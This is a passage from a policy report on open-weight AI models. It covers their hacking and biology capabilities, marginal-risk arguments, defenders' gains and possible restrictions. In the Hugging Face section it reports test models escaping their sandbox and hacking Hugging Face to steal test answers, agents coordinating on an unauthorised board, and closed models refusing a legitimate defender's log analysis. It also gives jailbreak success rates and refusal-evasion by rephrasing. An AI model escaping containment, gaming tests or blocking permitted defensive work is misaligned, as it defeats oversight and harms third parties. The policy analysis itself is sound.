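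AISI found that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, December 8, 2026). The first was a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and weak login methods switched off (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on that network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest network.

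Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Kimi's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from 3% to 56%. But both can sometimes get past ordinary protections that the older 32-step test left out. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

Moonshot removed one kind of training data to limit the model's ability to write exploits. This may have had more effect than these results suggest, because an attack on a network also depends on stolen passwords and badly configured machines. AISI's result shows only that the removal did not keep the model below the level of Mythos 5 on whole attacks. The model might have scored even higher without it.

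### Estimates of the cyber lag

Several groups have now estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model by how long its tasks would take a human expert. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's estimate from October combines many cyber tests into one index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on it. The last row below counts the months from Mythos 5 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then of its weights:

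| Tester | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Tasks timed against human experts | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined scale | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

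Estimates of GLM-5.3's hacking ability differ. A lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found it nearly equal to Mythos Preview on both of its tests. One possible reason is that a combined index includes skills at which GLM-5.3 may be weaker, while Anthropic tested only building exploits, for which Z.ai may have trained the model particularly hard. The index is the better guide to hacking in general, but Anthropic's tests matter more for the specific danger that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

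AISI concludes that the lag between open-weight and closed models has stayed broadly the same since July. Even with a steady lag, the models people can download are improving rapidly. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* finds that, for models released since 2024, the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, an open-weight model 5.7 months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about half as long as the closed model can, but about twice as long as the open-weight model of half a year earlier could.

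### What the cyber tests leave out

The 32-step network is easier to attack than a real one. Its designers deliberately included an attack route, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. The institutes therefore conclude only that K3, which succeeded once, can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to. AISI's newer networks are better protected, but they are also simulations, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model has broken into real systems.

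Some scores may also reflect what a model remembers from training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Comparing that code with the altered version can reveal what the researchers changed. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when told not to, and Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. A model that relies on memory will do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. But many real targets run popular open-source software, so the memory still gives an attacker some advantage.

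Other features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to either of the models in its July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A limit on tokens can also stop a model before it has finished. GPT-5.3-Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Closed models benefit from bigger allowances too, so the lag may not change much. But a test that ends too early could wrongly place a model below a fixed threshold.

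The open-weight models cost less to run, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. A full run on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times. Extra runs help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and DeepSeek fell well short of finishing the attack.

The testers also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their maximum capability. With the safeguards on, the models will often refuse such requests from the public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the French safety group SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The published lag doesn't account for refusals. For someone who can't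 get around a closed model's safeguards, an open-weight model may already be the most capable one available.

Refusals depend heavily on how people phrase a request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without mentioning a crime. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). These figures are a minimum, because they exclude users who remove the refusals altogether.

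### Biology on paper

Testers have measured biological ability less thoroughly, partly because a realistic test would itself be dangerous. Most published results concern whether a model will answer sensitive questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI checked the answers for detail but not accuracy, so the result is evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but almost no evidence about how much a bioterrorist could learn from the model.

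SaferAI did measure ability, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. The model again refused nothing. But a model's score doesn't show how much better a person does with the model's help. To measure that, researchers have to give some people the model and others only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how much language models help novices with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Its eight sets of tasks include questions about viruses and problems that require programming. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training outside biology did the longer programming tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a margin of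 error from 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

The groups were small, especially the ten people who answered the written questions, but the effect was large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it. Open-weight models could probably give similar help by mid-2026, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

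### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on the most realistic trial so far. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan before starting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design without having authority over it.

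*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference in how many people completed the whole workflow: about 5% of those with language models (four people) and about 7% of those without (five people). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so models might not help at all or might help considerably.

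A model that made novices four times as accurate on the computer tasks made little difference to whether they could finish the practical work. Much of that work depends on clean technique, patience and noticing when something has gone wrong, so a person can fail at it even with good instructions. High scores on knowledge tests are therefore poor evidence that a model can turn a novice into a bioweapon maker.

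The trial is reassuring only about models and users like the ones it tested. So few people finished in either group that it could have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Its participants were novices, so it didn't test whether a model would help a trained biologist who is stuck on one difficult step. The organisers provided the laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find one. Newer models may also be better at guiding people through practical problems, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are stronger than the closed models of mid-2025.

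A repeat of the trial with a current open-weight model, its refusals removed, would be worth more than another dozen question-and-answer tests.

### Where the largest models stand

OpenAI's thresholds are the most useful published ones for this comparison because they specify abilities in both fields. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 appears to have reached the High threshold by automating exploits for flaws in Firefox. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached it by automating whole attacks on a network with standard protections, although a critic could argue that the network, which belonged to a small simulated company, was not defended well enough to count.

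OpenAI's practice supports the same conclusion. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High at its release in February 2026, and by June AISI had found GLM-5.2 equal to that model on short tasks. OpenAI made this decision partly as a precaution, so matching GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. But the later open-weight models are clearly stronger than GLM-5.2, and it would be hard to argue that they fall below High when OpenAI gave that rating to a weaker model.

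None of these open-weight models seems to have reached Critical, OpenAI's upper capability level. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on AISI's hardest network. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the same interval, they will match today's closed models by about mid-2027. OpenAI has already said it cannot rule out Critical for one of its newer systems.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it in effect set a threshold for cyber capability. Anyone can now download a model that, by Anthropic's scores, is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

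Whether open-weight models have reached dangerous capability in biology depends on whether one goes by what companies did or by what their thresholds require. Anthropic tightened its protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI began treating its models as High capability in biology with ChatGPT Agent that July, because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The best open-weight models now meet that precautionary standard, since they are more capable in general than either system and only months behind the current frontier in biology.

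As worded, OpenAI's threshold requires more, namely that a model meaningfully help novices. The laboratory trial is the most direct test of this, and the mid-2025 models did not clearly pass it. Nobody has shown that any open-weight model gives novices this much help.

### Where models for home hardware stand

Almost none of this evidence comes from models that people can run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, like K3, has roughly 3 trillion weights, so it too needs several linked Macs. Z.ai's models are smaller. If GLM-5.3 is about the size of GLM-5, which had 744 billion weights, it takes up about 370 GB at 4 bits per weight and would fit on a single 512 GB Mac. A rich hobbyist or a criminal with moderate funds could then privately run a model above the High threshold, though a long attack would be much slower than on a rented server.

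For ordinary gaming PCs and cheaper Macs, the best evidence is from 2025. CAISI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version takes up about 60 GB and fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. CAISI recorded these scores on two older cyber tests, one using known flaws in web software and the other a set of hacking puzzles:

| Model | Known flaws (CVE-Bench) | Puzzles (Cybench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
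| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |

On the short hacking puzzles, gpt-oss beat open-weight models many times its size and even one of the leading closed models, so size was a poor guide to skill at these tasks. But gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both fields, even after OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses. Small models have improved since then, and none of the evaluations in this section covers a current model that can run on a gaming graphics card.

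Models that can run on a gaming card are probably still below High in cybersecurity. The best of them were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on general tests in 2025, and open-weight models of all sizes seem to lag two or three months more in hacking than they do in general. If both patterns hold, a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview could run on a gaming card sometime between now and the summer of 2027. Small models may take longer to catch up on long attacks than on short tasks, as happened with GLM-5.2.

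In biology, a small model may already give a novice much of the help that the models in the laboratory trial gave, because models that people can run at home should by now roughly match the closed models of mid-2025 on knowledge tests. Those closed models helped little with laboratory work, so this is less cause for alarm. But if a later trial found that a stronger model helped a lot, there would be perhaps a year before people could run an equivalent at home.

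## How much risk open release adds and whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if criminals already have something just as good. Researchers therefore often judge an open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models, tools and information. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. But people who agree on it can still reach very different conclusions, depending on what they compare the release with and how much they think it helps defenders.

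### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that would happen without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
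4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A researcher might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

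Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk of hackers, from individuals to states, finding software flaws to exploit. Hackers already had automated tools for this, including programs that bombard software with unusual input until it crashes. Companies already layered their protections, so that one flaw wouldn't expose everything, and paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to automate the search. They also doubted that developers of closed models could reliably prevent such use, because a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security engineer. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.

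They stated two assumptions that matter more now than they did in 2024. The first, that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, still holds to some extent, because closed models are several months ahead in hacking and their developers give selected defenders early access. The second, that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, looks much less safe now that GLM-5.3 has turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. The evidence at the fourth step has also changed, since investigators have caught hackers using open-weight models. The method is still sound, but its 2024 result is not a finding about the models of late 2026.

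The method does not always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues found that, even in 2024, open-weight models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people who had not consented. One automated service on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older tools, but open-weight models made it much easier for people without expertise to depict a specific person.

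The researchers acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

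### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that successive releases can substantially increase total risk even if each one looks acceptable. This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly risk of some harm by 10% over the level just before it. After ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start:

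| Release | Total risk (100 before the first release) | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If each open release raised risk by 10%, starting from 100 points, the first would add 10 points and the tenth about 24. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would still report the same 10% every time. The 10% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real figure. The pace of releases is easier to estimate. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out between June and October 2026, so ten releases of that importance might take about a year.

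How much this matters depends on how large the risk already is. If a type of crime costs $10 billion a year, ten such releases would bring the cost to $26 billion. If it costs $1 million, they would bring it to $2.6 million, and few people would want a law to prevent that increase.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers of open-weight models, in particular, should not justify a release by comparing it with their previous one, because they can't withdraw it if the total risk becomes too high. Comparing a release with closed models has a similar weakness. A developer might justify publishing weights by pointing out that a closed model can already do the same things. If the closed model's developer later withdraws it or tightens its safeguards, that justification disappears, but people still have the weights.

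An open release can also affect how closed developers behave. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. Some of these frameworks, including OpenAI's, let the company relax its safeguards if a similar rival model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

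The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only under certain conditions. Some risks grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and an attacker may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. If an open release leads several developers of closed models to relax their safeguards, its marginal risk includes the harm from their decisions.

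### Fixing the baseline

One reply to the accumulation objection is to compare every new model with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, measuring a model's help against the tools of 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does much the same for phishing, ransomware and other attacks. It estimates the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, and then how much the risk would rise if all of them used it fully.

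In the example above, a rule against raising the risk more than 50% over its original level would stop the fifth release, but a rule against raising it more than 15% over the previous level would not stop any release.

But a fixed baseline exaggerates what a government can achieve by blocking a single model. If nine models are already in circulation, blocking the tenth keeps the risk at 236 instead of letting it rise to 259. The tenth model's developer could fairly object to being held responsible for the other nine. A government needs the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is tolerable, and the moving one to judge how much a particular decision would change it.

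A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time. To compare people using a new model with people using the internet of 2021, researchers have to recreate that internet, because ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers. A fixed baseline also works only if developers all choose the same one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines and warns that the total risk could rise undetected.

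At least one open-weight developer, Z.AI, accepts the objection. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, uses marginal risk, but Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Such a review is sensible, though the developer would be judging its own product.

Better defences can also offset the accumulating risk. If defenders reduced the risk by about 9% between one release and the next, it would never rise above 110. With a 5% reduction each time, ten releases would raise it by about 55% instead of 159%. Whether small additions add up to a large one therefore depends on how quickly defences improve, and advocates of open weights argue that open release speeds up that improvement.

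### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known evidence for that argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their maximum hacking ability.

The test, ExploitGym, ran on a network with no direct internet access, though the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, Artifactory, and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. OpenAI believes they were trying to cheat on the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, broke in, and took them from its production database.

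Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruders used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then collected login credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. An independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 AI agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

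Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts helped it detect the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours and estimate that this work would usually take days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company.

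The intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models. When the company published its account on July 16, it didn't know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

### What the incident can and cannot show

This was a real attack, and the safeguards on closed models obstructed a legitimate defender when time mattered. Hugging Face solved the problem by using a model on its own servers. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one, which is good advice whatever governments decide about future releases.

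Closed developers could have solved part of the problem by vetting defenders. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models for defensive work, and added Hugging Face after the attack. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. But a developer can't vet every hospital and small business in advance, and even a vetted customer has to send its confidential data to the developer.

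The incident only partly supports the industry letter. In the text Microsoft published, the signatories argue that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to attackers'. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but good enough to analyse what Sol had done. A rule that permitted GLM-5.2 but blocked more capable models would have left Hugging Face just as well equipped. But on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 had by June matched a closed model that OpenAI treated as High, so a ban on open release at that level could have removed the model Hugging Face used.

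Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had expert staff and powerful servers. Most organisations lack such servers, and one reader asked in the comments on the disclosure whether a Qwen model with 27 billion weights would be enough for an organisation without them. The incident doesn't show whether it would.

A single case can't show whether open weights help defenders more often than they help attackers. The attackers here were closed models with their safeguards reduced, so the incident is evidence only of what open weights can do for a defender. Uren thinks the usefulness of GLM-5.2 in this incident is a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models, but he also expects open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack before long and somebody to remove their safeguards.

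Hugging Face cautioned that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in OpenAI's statement, saying that AI safety requires broad access to AI for every defender. He may be right, but his company's business depends on open models.

### Software and living things

The industry letter and Dario Amodei's reply use different examples to discuss defence, so they could both be right about their own example even though they seem to contradict each other. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks, while Amodei's main counterexample, in his July statement for Anthropic, is biology. He worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case.

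In software, a defender who finds a flaw can often remove it for everyone. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw and others its models had found to Artifactory's maker. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's statement, Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a new version listed eight flaws, with OpenAI credited for finding them. Also in July, the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found them.

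These examples show that AI can help defenders a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that open weights do. OpenAI's own closed models found the Artifactory flaws, and the newsletter links the Linux disclosures to programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave selected researchers access to closed models. Such programmes can give defenders several months' head start before an open-weight model reaches the same level. But they leave out most people who run computer systems, who benefit mainly when someone else finds and fixes a flaw in the software they use.

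A fix protects people only once they have installed it, and publishing it also reveals the flaw to attackers. Suppose most people install an update within seven days of its release, and criminals need ten days to turn the fix into an attack, so most people are safe. If a model cuts the criminals' time to two days, many people are exposed for up to five days, even though the software's maker has been as quick as before. The maker can respond by sending out updates sooner. But nobody writes fixes for an abandoned program or an old router whose manufacturer has closed, so a model that finds flaws in those helps attackers much more than defenders.

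Defenders gain least where a model does harm that nobody can repair. An open-weight image model may help a website find and remove fake sexual pictures, but it can't stop a stranger from making them, and the person in the pictures has no equivalent of a software patch. Kapoor and colleagues thought the most practical defence was to target the distribution of the pictures and of models adapted to make them.

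Biology is the most worrying case because an attack could kill a very large number of people before any defence was ready. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes this point in answer to the letter. Even if an advanced model helped to develop a vaccine, many people would die before they could get it. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time, and a better model for designing vaccines wouldn't have shortened either by much.

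The Center for AI Safety's claim that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders is too broad. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance uncertain and the evidence limited, and for well-maintained software it may favour defenders in the long run. In biology, some defences work before an attack, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

Restricting access also hurts defenders less in biology than in software. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, and any of them might need a model that understands attacks. Far fewer laboratories need help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer or a government could vet most of them. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that the added risk from novices in biology is still small. If a stronger model did give novices substantial help, vetted access to a closed model could give defenders most of what they would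 get from open weights.

By filtering training data, developers may be able to publish a model that knows a lot about software but little about pathogens. Tse and colleagues report that filtering out dangerous material is one of the most durable protections for open weights. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training much better than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because an attacker can supply the missing information through a web search. Filtering is also less suitable for preventing hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a program as to help a defender repair one.

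## Whether restrictions would work and what they would cost

A restriction on open-weight models is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. If releasing a model would do harm *H*, and a rule would prevent a share *s* of that harm but cause harm *C*, then *sH* must be greater than *C*. Most of the dispute is about *H*, but *s* can be close to zero even when *H* is very large, because criminals ignore rules addressed to them. A rule reduces misuse only if it binds someone the criminals depend on, such as a developer, hosting company or chip supplier.

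### Compulsory testing

A testing rule for developers stops no attack by itself, but it lets governments learn what a model can do, and it is cheap. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a well-equipped CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

The European Union already requires tests of the most powerful models. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation, but exempts open-source developers from most of that work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI*, the exemption covers only models that pose no systemic risk and were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Above that level, developers of open and closed models alike must test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

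The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first, so K3 would probably not qualify at any size. The Act applies to foreign developers who offer models in Europe. The European Commission can fine them or order them to withdraw a model from the market, but Europeans who have already downloaded the weights would still have them.

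No American law requires such tests, and the White House's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. This exclusion can have odd results. MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which would have put a very similar model outside the review.

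Developers can test what an open-weight model is able to do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did by retraining gpt-oss. Some people think testing these models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards, but that is a good objection only to tests run with the safeguards on.

A government can test published weights without anyone's permission, even if a foreign developer refuses to take part. It is harder to test a model before its weights are published. People could use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service for eleven days before the weights came out, and the British and American institutes published their results within that period. A rule requiring every developer to offer a hosted version for a few weeks first would give testers the same chance before each release.

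Governments also have to publish what they find. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated, according to the Just Security article, whose author was then working on AI diplomacy at the State Department. The article also describes how voluntary standards can become binding without a new law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, can't force anyone to follow its guidelines, but the Pentagon requires defence contractors to follow one of the institute's security guides.

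### Conditions on release

Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a stronger measure, but it might be unconstitutional in the United States if courts treat weights as speech. There is a partial precedent in encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption code, though the court later withdrew the ruling. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads weights, so the argument for protecting weights is weaker.

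A 1965 US Supreme Court ruling on film licensing suggests how the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends might work. The Court required states that licensed films to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. If weights were licensed on those terms, developers could publish whenever test results were inconclusive, and many results near a threshold will be inconclusive.

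Export licensing has mostly not tested restrictions on open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the export of certain closed models' weights but broadly exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that the US government has since removed those controls.

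An open-weight developer would find such a licence even harder to comply with, because people can download weights without opening an account. An earlier Just Security article points out that export controls would force open developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

Some developers now set conditions for themselves. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which sorts each new model into one of three levels. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes what each level requires before DeepSeek publishes the weights:

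| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | It passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limit, and committee approval |

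DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish for risks of cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It runs these tests without the filters that protect its online service, which is the right way to test weights that people will run privately. The company now accepts that it may have to withhold some weights, which is significant because it did more than any other company to make Chinese open-weight releases famous.

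DeepSeek's policy has two weaknesses. First, its lower levels depend on what rivals have already published, so a model that counts as L2 today could count as L1 next year without becoming any safer. Small additions to risk could therefore build up, and only the fixed risk limit guards against this. Second, DeepSeek judges itself, through a committee of at least seven of its own managers and staff that brings in outsiders only when it sees a need.

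### Business use and hosting

A rule against using Chinese open-weight models at work would bind law-abiding American companies but barely affect criminals, who can download the same weights and don't depend on federal contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker could still have carried out the break-ins if every American company had given up DeepSeek a year earlier.

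The two House chairmen behind that report mainly want to prevent dependence. They compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies bought for years, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley reports that their 12 recommendations include limits on federal and infrastructure use and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. A bill advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

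Such rules could still protect the companies that obey them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That is a good reason to keep the model out of weapons software, but it has little to do with whether strangers can misuse the weights. A company could also break the rule unknowingly by buying a product built on a renamed derivative of the model.

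Limits on hosting would prevent more misuse. Most amateurs need a company to run a model as large as Kimi K3 for them. If American cloud companies refused to offer a dangerous model, some of those amateurs would give up or settle for a weaker one. Others would turn to hosts abroad, such as Moonshot itself. A more skilled attacker could rent a bare server and load the weights, and the cloud company could stop that only by inspecting what its customers run. Hosting limits would not affect models small enough to run on a gaming PC.

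The Commerce Department may already have the power to impose such limits on Chinese models through a programme that covers technology from foreign adversaries. It used this programme to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 and to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in January 2025. Just Security suggests that the department could similarly bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, company by company or as a category.

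*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. The two views are compatible because a hosting rule regulates what companies do with weights, not the weights themselves. But the programme couldn't reach an equally dangerous American model, which is an obvious gap in a safety measure.

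The Entity List does even less about downloads, because it restricts only what Americans may export to a listed company. Anyone can legally download GLM-5.3, although its developer, Zhipu, is on the list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no Chinese company for distillation by mid-October.

### A national ban on release

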